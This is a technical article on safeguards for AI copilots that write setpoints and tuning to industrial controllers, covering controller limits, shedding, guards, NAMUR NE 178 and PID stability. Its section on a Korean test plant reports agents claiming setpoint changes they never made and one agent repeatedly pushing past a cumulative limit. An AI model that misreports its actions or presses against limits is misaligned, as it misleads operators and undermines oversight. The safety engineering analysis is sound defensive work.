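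In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the controller was in routine production and had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Control Global reported his remarks in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain it, the DCS alarms, interlocks and safety systems remain active, and operators can switch it off.

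The Yokkaichi case is good evidence that an AI can move valves safely for years, even though the account comes from the vendor and its customer. It is weaker evidence for giving a copilot the same authority on the heated vessel. The two valves at Yokkaichi had no working automatic loop before, so the AI replaced an operator's manual adjustments without removing any protection. ENEOS chose the tower for that reason, and Sakura said it did not want to replace conventional control where that already worked. On the vessel, an AI that wrote the valve position would replace a working temperature loop.

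The controller's task is also narrow, with two outputs and one main measurement, the level. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target. Operators were still uneasy at first, and during the 35 days several phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was using the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

It is not entirely clear from Yokogawa's accounts how long any one version of the model has run. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa lists as a strength that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, a new and more stable version started running in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns, but engineers probably revised the controller at least once during the four-year record.

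Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global gives the limits on the two valves or says whether the DCS or the AI package enforces them. The fallback is to switch off the AI, which returns the valves to operators who used to adjust them every 15 minutes, but after four years fewer of those operators will have had recent practice.

### Programs that write setpoints

Programs that write setpoints have a much longer record. Most of them use model-predictive control (MPC), which refineries began to adopt in the 1970s. In a 2003 survey, Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 MPC applications, using vendor-supplied figures.

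An MPC program contains a model of how the process responds to each setpoint, which engineers usually build by making small test moves on the running plant. Every minute or so, it predicts the next hour or two and looks for the series of setpoint changes that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y − r)² + λ Σ (Δs)²

subject to s_min ≤ s ≤ s_max, |Δs| ≤ d and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

- y is a predicted process value, such as product purity, and r is its target.
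- s is the setpoint that the program writes, and Δs is the change in it from one step to the next.
- λ decides how heavily large moves count against a plan.
- d is the largest change allowed in one step.

The program writes only the first setpoint change in the series, and the PID controllers carry it out. A minute later, the program reads the plant again and makes a new plan, so an error in the model doesn't build up unchecked.

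Yokogawa points out that this kind of control lets a plant run closer to its limits. This is usually more profitable, since a slightly hotter vessel may produce more per hour. A program that writes setpoints may therefore spend much of its time at the highest value it is allowed to enter, which is another reason to work out the vessel's worst case at 88 °C.

The MPC record supports having an outside program supply setpoints for local controllers to carry out, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Engineers can test an MPC program by feeding it the same measurements and checking that it makes the same moves, and its model covers a fixed list of variables. A copilot may respond differently to the same situation when the wording of a request changes. The survey also counted installations rather than accidents, so it gives no failure rate even for MPC.

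Google's data centres provided the best-known early example of machine learning in this role. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first used it in 2016 to recommend cooling settings to operators. The version DeepMind described in 2018 controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the program took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%. The local system's check was the most useful part for plant control because it didn't depend on the program applying its own constraints correctly.

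Refineries are now starting to use reinforcement learning in the same role. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes agents that train on a simulation built from years of plant history and then send new setpoints every few minutes in closed loop, without waiting for an operator. They learn to raise profit or save energy while respecting safety and equipment constraints. A learned constraint is weaker than a limit in the controller because the agent may violate it in conditions the simulation didn't cover.

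### The Borouge pilot

The programs above mostly improve a process that is already running normally. A Honeywell agent at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, had the harder job of handling abnormal situations. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), a Honeywell article, reports that the agent identified and corrected them by itself, with minimal operator oversight. It worked on a live plant, after trials that Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* dates to 2025. Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, in June, when Borouge had not yet assessed opportunities to extend it across Ruwais and its other sites.

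Neither Ford nor Honeywell lists the values the agent could write, the limits on them or the number of corrections it made, so its write authority and tier at Ruwais are unknown. Product descriptions suggest some likely bounds, though the pilot may have used an earlier version.

One way to limit a copilot's setpoint moves is to approve its responses in advance. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, Honeywell's Colin Hams says that a small language model turns written procedures into automated instructions, and that a plant's own experts verify every situation before the operators can use it. The system therefore doesn't make up its response during an upset. Such an agent resembles a batch system with approved recipes more than a copilot that can choose any setpoint between 75 and 88 °C.

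It is less certain whether anyone approves each move as it is made. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* describes a system that users can pause and that makes changes they have accepted. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* says it can also carry out approved actions autonomously. The "minimal operator oversight" at Ruwais fits the autonomous arrangement better, with engineers giving approval beforehand.

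The product may also write something with more authority than a setpoint. Hams's example of autonomous action is replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. On the vessel, a calculated value 5 °C too low would make the liquid hotter and the alarm late without changing the setpoint, as would the −5 °C correction in the calculation block. By the limits test, replacing the reading is a configuration write, even though its purpose is to keep the process steady.

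The safety system would then matter more than usual. Honeywell's Johan School said at the company's 2026 user conference that, by default, Experion has no access to the safety controller or its application. That would prevent the agent from accessing the trip on a plant that uses Honeywell's safety system and hasn't changed that default. Neither Honeywell's announcement nor Ford's article mentions the arrangement at Ruwais, so operators considering the product should ask for the full list of values it can write, including any measurements it can replace.

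### A setpoint of 11,100 at Oldsmar

The best-known case of a setpoint far outside the envelope occurred at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. The plant adds sodium hydroxide, or lye, to its drinking water to control acidity and remove metals. On February 5, 2021, someone changed the setpoint from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million.

ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) gives the first official account, in which an unknown intruder used the plant's remote-access software for three to five minutes. An operator saw the intruder's change and immediately reversed it. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said pH alarms would have alerted staff if nobody had noticed. Officials also said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers (Connecticut Public, 2021).

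Two years later, the FBI told the news site CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant* also quotes Braithwaite, who had left the city by then, calling the incident a "non-event". He said the FBI found no evidence of outside access and thought the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it. The FBI's own statement neither ruled out an intruder nor blamed the employee.

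A typing error is plausible. Water-ISAC, the water industry's security information centre, suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the two zeros of the old value, 100. That mistake would turn 111 into 11,100 and 110 into 11,000, the figure CyberScoop cites from an Idaho National Laboratory report. A typing error explains such an oddly specific number better than an attacker's choice does, though the match doesn't prove the theory.

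The cause matters to the police but much less to the design of the control system, which accepted a value 111 times the normal one. A copilot that misplaced a decimal point or misread a unit could make the same request. The operator who reversed the change was watching the screen when it happened, but nobody should count on someone watching at all hours, especially in a plant where software changes setpoints every few minutes.

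Instrumentation Tools, a site for control engineers, uses Oldsmar to argue for limiting setpoint entries to practical, physically possible values. It considers 11,100 parts per million physically impossible at the plant. If so, the dosing equipment would have fallen short of that target but could still have added far too much lye. An upper limit of, say, 150 parts per million would have blocked the write, whoever made it. The site advises putting such limits in the controller's code wherever possible, instead of in the scripts behind the operator's screen.

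## How the control system limits a written value

The 88 °C limit on the heated vessel's setpoint could sit in the copilot's own software, in a guard (a separate program that checks each write before it reaches the controller), or in the temperature controller itself. A limit in any of these places can stop a slip like the one suspected at Oldsmar, but not all of them keep working when the copilot misbehaves or an intruder takes it over.

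### Three places for a limit

The weakest limit on a written value is an instruction in the copilot's prompt, since a language model can overlook or misapply it. A fixed check in the tool's code is better. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a language-model tool that sets up networked instruments. Ordinary code checks each request before anything goes onto the network and reads back every value afterwards. For Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, the code accepts eight kinds of command, and register addresses from 1 to 65,534. The tests used simulated devices. Such checks catch malformed requests, but an address check would accept a setpoint of 110 °C just as it would one of 85 °C.

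A check coded into the tool runs on the tool's computer, so an intruder who controls that computer can delete the check or send commands without it.

| Where the limit is | The copilot makes a mistake | An intruder controls the copilot's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | may fail | fails |
| Fixed check in the tool's code | holds | fails |
| Guard on the same computer | holds | may fail |
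| Guard on another computer | holds | holds, if the copilot's computer has no other route to the controller |
| Controller | holds | holds |

The last two rows assume that the copilot's account can't change the limits themselves.

Another advantage of a controller limit over a guard is that it acts on the number the PID equation uses, so it applies no matter which computer sent the value or by what route. But a controller limit usually just compares one value with one or two fixed numbers, while a guard can also check how often the copilot has written, what the operator did a minute ago and whether a second vessel is ready. A plant that lets a copilot write should have both.

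### The controller's own checks

Many controllers follow Foundation Fieldbus, a standard for networked instruments. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010) describes how its PID function handles a setpoint from an outside program.

The controller checks the mode first. Each controller has a list of permitted modes. Yokogawa confirms that, in its version, a controller can change to automatic, cascade or either of the remote modes only if that mode is on the list. On the vessel, the temperature controller's list would include remote cascade so that the copilot can supply a setpoint. Neither controller's list would include remote output, so no outside program could supply the steam demand or the valve position directly. The list is the same for every account, however. Operators need manual mode, so it has to stay on the list, and only permissions can keep a copilot from selecting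 it.

The control system next applies the low and high setpoint limits, 75 and 88 °C on the vessel, and then the rate limits, which make the setpoint ramp towards a new value. With a rate limit of 0.2 °C a minute, a move from 85 to 88 °C would take 15 minutes. The ramp avoids a sudden jump in steam and gives an operator time to notice the change. Setting the rate limit to zero removes the limit.

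The controller then calculates its output and applies the output limits. In Endress+Hauser's version, these limits apply in every mode unless an engineer selects an option that removes them in manual. Yokogawa explains the same option this way: "Trust the operator to do the right thing." If a copilot can put the controller in manual, selecting this option means trusting the copilot too.

An output limit can trim the worst surges of steam, but neither it nor a limit on the valve position can replace a setpoint limit, because a limit that allows enough steam for cold feed also allows too much for normal feed.

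The controller also reports the setpoint it is using, which Fisher defines as the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting. The status of this value can show that it is at its high or low limit. A copilot that requests 95 °C and gets back 88 °C can tell that the controller clamped its request to the nearest allowed value. Some settings prevent this check. One option in Yokogawa's controllers returns the measured temperature instead of the setpoint, so the copilot might see 85.3 °C and be unable to tell what happened to its request.

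The last mechanism is shedding to a local mode when valid setpoints stop arriving. Here is the whole order, leaving out manual and ordinary cascade:

```
every cycle:
    if the requested mode is permitted: switch to it
    if mode is remote cascade and no valid setpoint
       has arrived within the timeout:
        shed to the chosen local mode

    if mode is remote cascade:
        sp = setpoint from the outside program
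        if "obey limits" is on: clamp sp to the low and high limits
    if mode is automatic:
        target = local setpoint, clamped to the low and high limits
        move sp towards target, no faster than the rate limit

    output = PID(sp, measurement)
    clamp output to the output limits
    report sp to the outside program
```

### Choosing how a controller sheds

Endress+Hauser offers eight shedding options. The controller can switch to automatic, manual, its previous mode, or the next local mode on its permitted list, each with or without an automatic return.

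Automatic mode suits the vessel best, because manual mode would freeze the steam demand at its last value even if the feed changed. "No return" is also the better choice for a copilot, because an operator then has to hand the loop back to it. With an automatic return, a copilot on a bad network connection could take and lose control many times an hour.

A language model may take a minute to answer, so a timeout of 20 seconds would expire while it was still working. A small relay program can prevent this by repeating the copilot's last setpoint every few seconds, but it should stop when the copilot stops running. Otherwise, the relay can go on repeating 87 °C for days after the copilot has crashed, and the controller will never shed.

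Engineers can also disable shedding accidentally. When a controller keeps dropping out of remote cascade, the troubleshooting table in *PID Function Block*, a manual page for a Fieldbus instrument, suggests raising the timeout if it is too low. An engineer might try zero instead, but that turns shedding off, according to *The Resource Block*, another Fieldbus manual page. A user in the Emerson forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)* likewise says that shedding in DeltaV needs a time above zero. In Endress+Hauser's controllers, the timeout applies to the whole device, so one change affects every PID function in it.

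Shedding happens only when values stop arriving or arrive marked as bad. A compromised copilot that sends 88 °C every second, marked as good, will keep control of the setpoint.

### The gap in remote cascade

In the pseudocode, a controller in automatic mode always applies the high and low setpoint limits. In remote cascade, the mode designed for outside programs, it applies them only if an engineer has selected the option "Obey SP limits if Cas or RCas", a condition that a plant could easily overlook. Yokogawa says the limits normally restrict a setpoint only when it is "entered by a human interface device". The rate limits don't apply in remote cascade at all.

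DeltaV works the same way. *Interesting and Useful Features of the DeltaV PID Controller*, a presentation by Emerson consultant Beall, says that obeying the setpoint limits is optional in cascade and remote cascade modes, and that rate limiting works only in automatic mode.

The arrangement made sense for ordinary cascade control. Emerson's *Tips When Using DeltaV PID Control* (2009) reports Beall's advice that it is usually best not to apply setpoint limits to a controller in cascade. When a level controller sets a flow controller's target, Beall would limit the level controller's output instead. That output is the flow controller's setpoint, so one limit is enough. In remote cascade, though, the copilot replaces the outer controller, so any limit on its output is inside the copilot itself.

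Suppose the vessel is steady at 85 °C with 600 kg/h of steam, and the copilot requests 95 °C in remote cascade:

| | Option off | Option on |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint the controller uses | 95 °C | 88 °C |
| Immediate rise in steam demand | 200 kg/h | 60 kg/h |
| Steam flow once the liquid settles | 700 kg/h | 630 kg/h |
| High alarm at 92 °C | sounds on the way up | stays quiet unless the temperature overshoots |
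| Distance from the trip once settled | 3 °C | 10 °C |

With the option off, the vessel settles at its safe operating limit, and a small overshoot on the way there could trip it. The configuration screen shows a high setpoint limit of 88 °C whether the option is on or off. An engineer who only checks that number, or tests it by typing 95 °C at an operator station with the controller in automatic, will conclude that the limit works. The test has to be run in remote cascade from the copilot's own account.

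Selecting the option closes half the gap. For the missing rate limit there are three partial remedies.

According to Beall, DeltaV's setpoint filter works in remote cascade, although Emerson's built-in documentation doesn't mention this. The filter moves the setpoint at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With a time constant of 10 minutes, a request for 2 °C more starts at 0.2 °C a minute and a request for 10 °C more starts at 1 °C a minute. The filter therefore prevents a sudden jump, but it applies large mistaken changes fastest, when a safeguard should apply them slowest.

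Endress+Hauser's output function, which passes the final signal to the valve, can apply rate limits in remote cascade mode as well as in automatic and cascade. These limit how fast the valve moves, which softens the effect of a sudden request but also slows the controller's response to real disturbances.

The most thorough remedy is a few lines of control logic in the controller. The copilot writes an intermediate value, and the logic clamps it, ramps it and passes it on as the setpoint. This works only if the copilot's account has no permission to write the setpoint directly.

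A plant could also leave the temperature controller in automatic and let the copilot overwrite the local setpoint, as an operator would. The limits and rate limits then apply by default. But shedding on a timeout exists only in the remote modes, so if the copilot crashes after writing 88 °C, the setpoint stays at 88 °C until someone changes it. Automatic is probably the better choice for a copilot that moves the setpoint twice a day, because a crash leaves a permitted target and a working controller, but the timeout is worth having if the copilot moves the setpoint every minute.

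### Mitsubishi, Rockwell and Siemens

Other makers have closed parts of this gap and opened others.

| Controller function | High and low limits on an outside program's setpoint | Rate limits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Fieldbus PID | only if an engineer selects the option | none |
| DeltaV PID | only if an engineer selects the option | none |
| Mitsubishi | only if an engineer enables the limiter | apply |
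| Rockwell | apply, initially 0 to 100 | apply, but initially unlimited |

*2-degree-of-freedom Advanced PID Control*, a manual section on one of Mitsubishi's PID functions, lists a separate mode for setpoints from a host computer. The rate limiter works in that mode, and so do the high and low limits if enabled. In another mode, labelled CASDR, neither the rate limiter nor the high and low limits work. Much as with Foundation Fieldbus, whether the limits apply depends on a switch that is separate from the limits.

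Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* separates the source of a command from the loop's mode. An outside program can supply the setpoint while the loop is in automatic, and the function clamps whichever setpoint is selected. The function reports the clamped target, the setpoint after ramping and a flag that shows when clamping is active. An engineer must enable an outside program as a source before it can take control, which is a good default.

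The default limit values are less protective. If nobody changes the initial limits of 0 and 100, the vessel's temperature setpoint can be set to 100 °C, which is above its trip point. Rockwell also skips the output limits in manual mode by default, the opposite of Endress+Hauser's choice, and offers an option to skip the rate limits during maintenance, interlock or override.

Siemens' *PCS 7 Industry Library für PCS 7* (2014) covers the link between an outside program and a group of controllers. The setpoint limits belong to the individual controller functions, which Siemens describes in a separate manual. Before one supervisory function hands the group to the outside program, it checks that the program is running, that every controller is ready and that the relevant measurements are sound. This check accepts simulated measurements, so a test value that someone forgot to remove could pass.

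The supervisor then repeatedly sets a signal to false and waits for the outside program to set it back to true. If that takes too long, the supervisor can switch to a standby copy of the program. If no copy responds, the supervisor raises an alarm and withdraws its permission for outside control. This check is more useful for a copilot than a timeout on the setpoint alone, because it tests the program directly and can release several loops together. A relay that answered on the copilot's behalf would still defeat it.

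### Clamping or refusing

All four limiters in the table above clamp. Suppose a copilot should write 85.0 °C but drops the decimal point and writes 850. The controller replaces 850 with 88, the vessel warms by 3 °C and the steam flow eventually rises by 30 kg/h. If the copilot writes 8.5 instead, the vessel cools to 75 °C. A system that refused either request would have left the setpoint at 85 °C. Clamping keeps the vessel inside its permitted range, but it turns a meaningless request into a setpoint change, always to the edge of the range.

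The case for clamping is that some requests are wrong only in size. Suppose the vessel is at 87 °C and behaving oddly, and the copilot requests 74 °C to cool it. Clamping the request to the 75 °C limit gives nearly the cooling requested, whereas refusing it leaves the vessel at 87 °C. Optimisers that work close to a limit have a similar problem in normal operation, since a rounding error can produce a request for 88.1 °C and a refusal would leave an old setpoint in place.

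A sensible rule is to clamp requests that fall slightly outside the range and refuse those further out. With a margin of 2 °C, this rule would clamp 74 °C to 75 °C and 88.1 °C to 88 °C, and would refuse 8.5, 95 and 850 °C. Standard controller functions don't offer this, so a guard or extra logic must refuse the requests, with the controller's clamp as a backup if that fails.

Either way, the copilot needs to check the result. If it requests 95 °C, gets 88 °C and doesn't check, it may tell the operator that the vessel is heading for 95 °C. The operator could then cut the steam by hand for no reason.

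It is not always clear which of the two a product does, but one test write will show it. For example, Yokogawa writes that in automatic mode a value above the high limit "cannot be set", which could describe either.

### Limits that move, and limits on change

A fixed limit has to suit every condition the plant runs in. If an acidic feed makes temperatures above 84 °C risky for the vessel's walls, engineers can either keep the limit at 84 °C all year or have the control logic lower it to 84 °C whenever the acidic feed is running.

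A limit that changes with the feed can fall below the current setpoint. Mitsubishi's function rechecks the limits in every control cycle, so a setpoint of 87 °C would drop to the new limit of 84 °C when the feed changed. It applies the rate limit before the high and low limits, so the drop would happen at once. Rockwell's applies the high and low limits first, so the drop would be gradual if someone had set a rate limit. The changing limit is also only as reliable as the value that identifies the current feed. If the copilot can write that value, it can raise its own limit.

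In the Emerson forum thread *Operator entered SP errors*, DeltaV users discussed operators who enter setpoints with the decimal point in the wrong place. The engineer who started the thread had found that ramps and limits don't always prevent an upset. A ramp only slows the move to a wrong setpoint, and a wide permitted range still allows many wrong ones. One suggestion was a prompt that asks the operator to confirm a large change, but a copilot that writes without using the screen would bypass it.

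Another engineer shared a few lines of logic that keep moving the limits so that they bracket the present setpoint:

high limit = min(present setpoint + tolerance, highest allowed value)

low limit = max(present setpoint − tolerance, lowest allowed value)

With a tolerance of 1 °C and a setpoint of 85 °C, the vessel would accept only 84 to 86 °C. This works well against a human typing error, since 850 becomes 86 and the operator sees at once that something is wrong. It is much weaker against software, where automatic retries are common. A copilot that requests 88 °C gets 86 °C, and the accepted range becomes 85 to 87 °C. If the copilot detects the shortfall and tries again, it gets 87 °C, and on the third try it gets 88 °C. The climb could take a few seconds.

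So a limit on step size needs a waiting time between steps. The wait also gives the vessel time to warm after each change. A copilot that writes again before the first change has taken effect may keep adding heat that the vessel doesn't need.

Small steps with pauses can still add up. With steps of 0.5 °C and a wait of 10 minutes, a copilot can take the vessel from 85 to 88 °C in 50 minutes. Two further limits deal with that:

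- An hourly limit of 1 °C allows two such steps in any hour.
- A cumulative limit of 2 °C stops the copilot at 87 °C until an operator confirms the new setpoint.

With both in place, the copilot needs at least 70 minutes to reach 87 °C and can't go further on its own. The cumulative limit works as intended if engineers set it to count from the last setpoint an operator entered. If it resets at midnight instead, the copilot could add 2 °C a day until it reached the fixed limit. A limit on net change also lets the copilot move the setpoint up and down indefinitely, so engineers should limit total movement too if wear or product quality is a concern.

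### Verification of Request

These limits apply to one setpoint at a time. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a fuller scheme, Verification of Request. It is meant to let software outside the control system request changes without direct write access. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates the recommendation, NE 178, to March 10, 2025.

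Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, set out the steps from the draft and built a prototype. The outside program sends its request to one server, and a second server deals with the control system. The two never let the program talk to the control system directly. A request passes through these steps:

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The first server checks who is asking and whether they may ask.
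2. **Verification.** It tests the request against true-or-false conditions that the plant owner has written.
3. **Mapping.** One of the servers translates the request into a specific value in the control system.
4. **Acceptance.** The second server checks whether the plant is in a suitable state and whether any people who need to be present are there.
5. **Mapping verification.** It checks that the change is still needed and possible. If a request contains several changes and one is impossible, it rejects them all.

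The servers log every request and reply. NAMUR wants plants to automate the acceptance step as far as they can, so the scheme doesn't rely on a person approving each change.

The prototype controls a simple water tank. An outside program may only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed. The program doesn't name the valve; the servers look it up. Before closing it, the servers check that the water level is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. If the tank is nearly empty, they reject the request, even though closing the valve is normally allowed.

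The mapping step is the biggest difference from an ordinary guard. On the vessel, a copilot would request "a slightly hotter product" and the plant's own software would determine which setpoint to move and by how much. This prevents the copilot from writing to the wrong value, but someone has to write and maintain the table that translates requests into setpoint changes, and a mistake in that table would affect every request.

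Rejecting a group of changes as a whole also matters, because applying only some of them can be unsafe. If a copilot requests more feed and more steam together and only the steam increase goes through, the vessel overheats, even though the full request would have been harmless.

According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the replies report the progress of an outside program's request without revealing the plant's internal workings. This improves security because an intruder can't map the limits as easily by trial and error. It also hinders a legitimate copilot, which may receive only a notice that its request was refused.

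### Fourteen runs on a Korean test plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how a guard works with language models. In this study from the Korea Institute of Energy Research, AI agents changed setpoints on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The plant supplies dried air to a test chamber at the institute, but it uses commercial equipment and several research groups rely on it every day. It is controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that does the same job as a DCS controller.

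Every command from an agent had to pass through a guard, which used the same code in all the runs:

```
for each command:
    refuse if this setpoint is not allowed in this run
    refuse if the value is outside its permitted range
    refuse if a person has written to the plant recently
    refuse if the change breaks an absolute limit, a step limit,
        an hourly or cumulative limit, or the waiting time
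    otherwise write the value and read it back
    log the command, accepted or refused
```

In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could do this by adjusting a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C by adjusting the supply air's temperature setpoint between 15 and 21 °C.

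Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, so the agents had to learn both from the guard's refusals. Most runs used GLM-5.2, one of the largest models with freely available weights, and some dew-point runs used a closed model, gpt-5.6-sol.

The guard received 61 commands and refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| the run did not allow that setpoint | 15 |
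| the change exceeded the cumulative limit | 9 |
| the step was too large | 1 |

The software rejected two more commands before they reached the guard, because they named a setpoint that the plant doesn't expose for writing.

The 41% refusal rate is high partly because of how the experiment was set up. Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint tried to change the chilled-water temperature, and the plant's own guidance is to adjust that together with the supply air. Those commands were reasonable, but the run did not allow them. The nine refusals at the cumulative limit are more worrying, because one agent kept trying to go further after it had reached the limit, until five refusals in a row ended its run.

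None of the 25 refusals was for a value outside the permitted range. The guard refused 15 of the commands for naming a forbidden setpoint before it checked their values, so some of those values may also have been out of range. Permissions could have stopped those commands too. The other ten contained values within range, so the standard high and low limits in a PID controller would not have stopped them. They were stopped by limits on change, which in most plants only a guard or custom logic could enforce. This small sample from one plant doesn't make range limits unnecessary, but it suggests that they miss some of the mistakes a copilot is likely to make.

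The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. The other two started with the chamber still warm from daytime experiments. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the target was reachable. The guard's cumulative limit of 3 °C on the supply air also made the temperature task hard, because it allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C. A tighter limit would have prevented the agents from completing the task.

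In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. During one temperature run, an agent sent nothing for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it said it had read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

GLM-5.2's reports were less reliable than those of gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. Depending on the run, between 24% and 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the data it had received, compared with 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol. In two runs, Joo and Kim put the current readings into each prompt and asked again when the agent answered without using its tools. In those runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these changes.

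False reports of this kind can mislead an operator who is deciding whether to step in, even though they don't move a valve. Joo and Kim conclude that the guard's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. On the vessel, the operator's screen should therefore take the copilot's changes from the guard's log or the controller, never from the copilot's own messages.

### Where the Korean guard ran

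Joo and Kim's guard ran in software between the agents and the PLC. They write that without such a layer the agents' commands would reach the controller, so the refusals didn't come from the PLC itself. They don't name the machine that ran the guard, but it may well have been the server beside the plant that hosts the AI assistant and gives operators a web page for changing setpoints.

If the guard ran on the copilot's own server, the experiment shows that such a guard can still work when agents make mistakes, repeat refused requests and misreport what they did. It doesn't test the guard against an intruder who controls the server or an agent that looks for a way around the guard. To cover those cases, the plant would have to move the guard to another machine and set up the network so that the copilot's server can't reach the PLC.

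Even then, the guard would cover only the agents' commands. Operators at this plant also change setpoints through its supervisory software. One of the past incidents Joo and Kim used as test cases was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. A range limit in the PLC would have applied to those changes as well.

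## Controller tuning

A tuning write leaves the vessel's target at 85 °C but changes how the controller responds to every later disturbance. While the feed is steady, the error is close to zero and the controller makes only small corrections, so bad tuning can go unnoticed until the feed changes days later.

### What the three constants do

To predict the effect of a new constant, an engineer needs a model of the process. The most used one, according to Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Optimal PI and PID Control of First-Order Plus Delay Processes*, has three numbers. On the heated vessel they are:

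- **Process gain, K = 2 °C per %.** Raising the temperature controller's output by one percentage point eventually warms the liquid by 2 °C. The output scale runs from 0 to 2,000 kg/h of steam, so 1% is 20 kg/h and the usual 600 kg/h is 30%.
- **Time constant, τ = 10 minutes.** This is how long the liquid takes to cover 63% of that change once it starts to respond.
- **Dead time, θ = 2 minutes.** This is the wait before the thermometer shows any response.

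On this scale, the controller's present gain of 20 kg/h per °C is 1% per °C. Suppose the feed suddenly warms by 10 °C, which would take the liquid to 95 °C if the controller did nothing. With an integral time of 10 minutes and no derivative term, the result depends on the gain as follows:

| Gain, % per °C | Highest temperature | Extra dead time the loop could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.3 °C | hours |
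| 1 | 88.2 °C | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 87.6 °C | 2 minutes |
| 5 | swings grow until the output reaches its limits | none |

A copilot could write 0.01 by entering 1% as a fraction. The liquid would then stay above the 92 °C alarm for nearly three hours unless someone intervened.

Doubling the gain to 2 lowers the peak but uses up most of the loop's tolerance for delay. If deposits on the thermometer later added the equivalent of two minutes of delay, the loop would start to oscillate. A copilot that judges tuning only by recent temperature errors will therefore tend to set the gain too high.

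A shorter integral time removes a lasting error sooner, but if it is too short, the controller keeps adding steam before the effect of earlier steam has appeared. With a gain of 1% per °C, the vessel's loop becomes unstable at integral times below about 1.5 minutes. A units mistake can cause this, because a controller that uses seconds will treat a "10" meant as minutes as 10 seconds. Beall reminds engineers to convert the time units when moving constants between systems.

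The derivative term damps swings but amplifies noise. If the reading jumps by 0.1 °C between two measurements a second apart, the derivative term changes the steam demand by 120 kg/h when the derivative time is one minute. Controllers usually filter the signal to reduce the effect of noise.

Lower settings aren't always safer either. Beall warns that on level loops, reducing the gain without lengthening the integral time can cause oscillation. He also describes DeltaV limits that speed up recovery after a controller's output has hit its end stop, by running the integral action 16 times faster while the output is outside them. The limits default to 0 and 100, which is a common problem in cascades, where the outer controller's output may run to thousands. On the vessel, this would cut the effective integral time from 10 minutes to less than 40 seconds, well inside the unstable region, even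 though none of the three tuning constants had changed.

Writing a new gain can also jolt the process. In the PID equation given earlier, the gain multiplies the running total, so doubling the gain at a steady 600 kg/h would immediately raise the output to 1,200 kg/h. Most commercial controllers avoid this by storing the integral term as an output value, but home-made PID code may not.

### Stability and margin

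A loop is stable if its swings die out after a disturbance. It becomes unstable when its corrections are large enough to sustain the swing and arrive half a cycle late, so that they push the temperature in the direction it is already moving.

With proportional control alone, the vessel reaches that point at a period of 7.4 minutes. Dead time accounts for 97° of the half-cycle delay of 180°, and the slow warming of the liquid for the other 83°. At such a short period the liquid has little time to respond, so 1% of output moves it by only 0.235 °C instead of 2 °C. A controller gain of 1/0.235, or about 4.25% per °C, makes up for that exactly, and the swing neither grows nor shrinks. In symbols, the limiting gain Ku and the frequency ω satisfy

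ωθ + arctan(ωτ) = π and Ku = √(1 + (ωτ)²) / K

The swings grow if the gain is above 4.25. Adding integral action with an integral time of 10 minutes lowers this limit to about 3.9. With that integral action and a gain of 5, the swings double in size about every eight minutes, and ordinary sensor noise is enough to start them. This instability would probably show on the trend within an hour, but a gain of 2 would not show because the loop is still stable.

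The size of a controller gain doesn't by itself show whether it is safe, so a single plant-wide limit would be too loose for some loops and too tight for others. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulate a process with a dead time of only 26 seconds. A standard tuning rule gives a gain of 5.18 for this process, and that gain works well.

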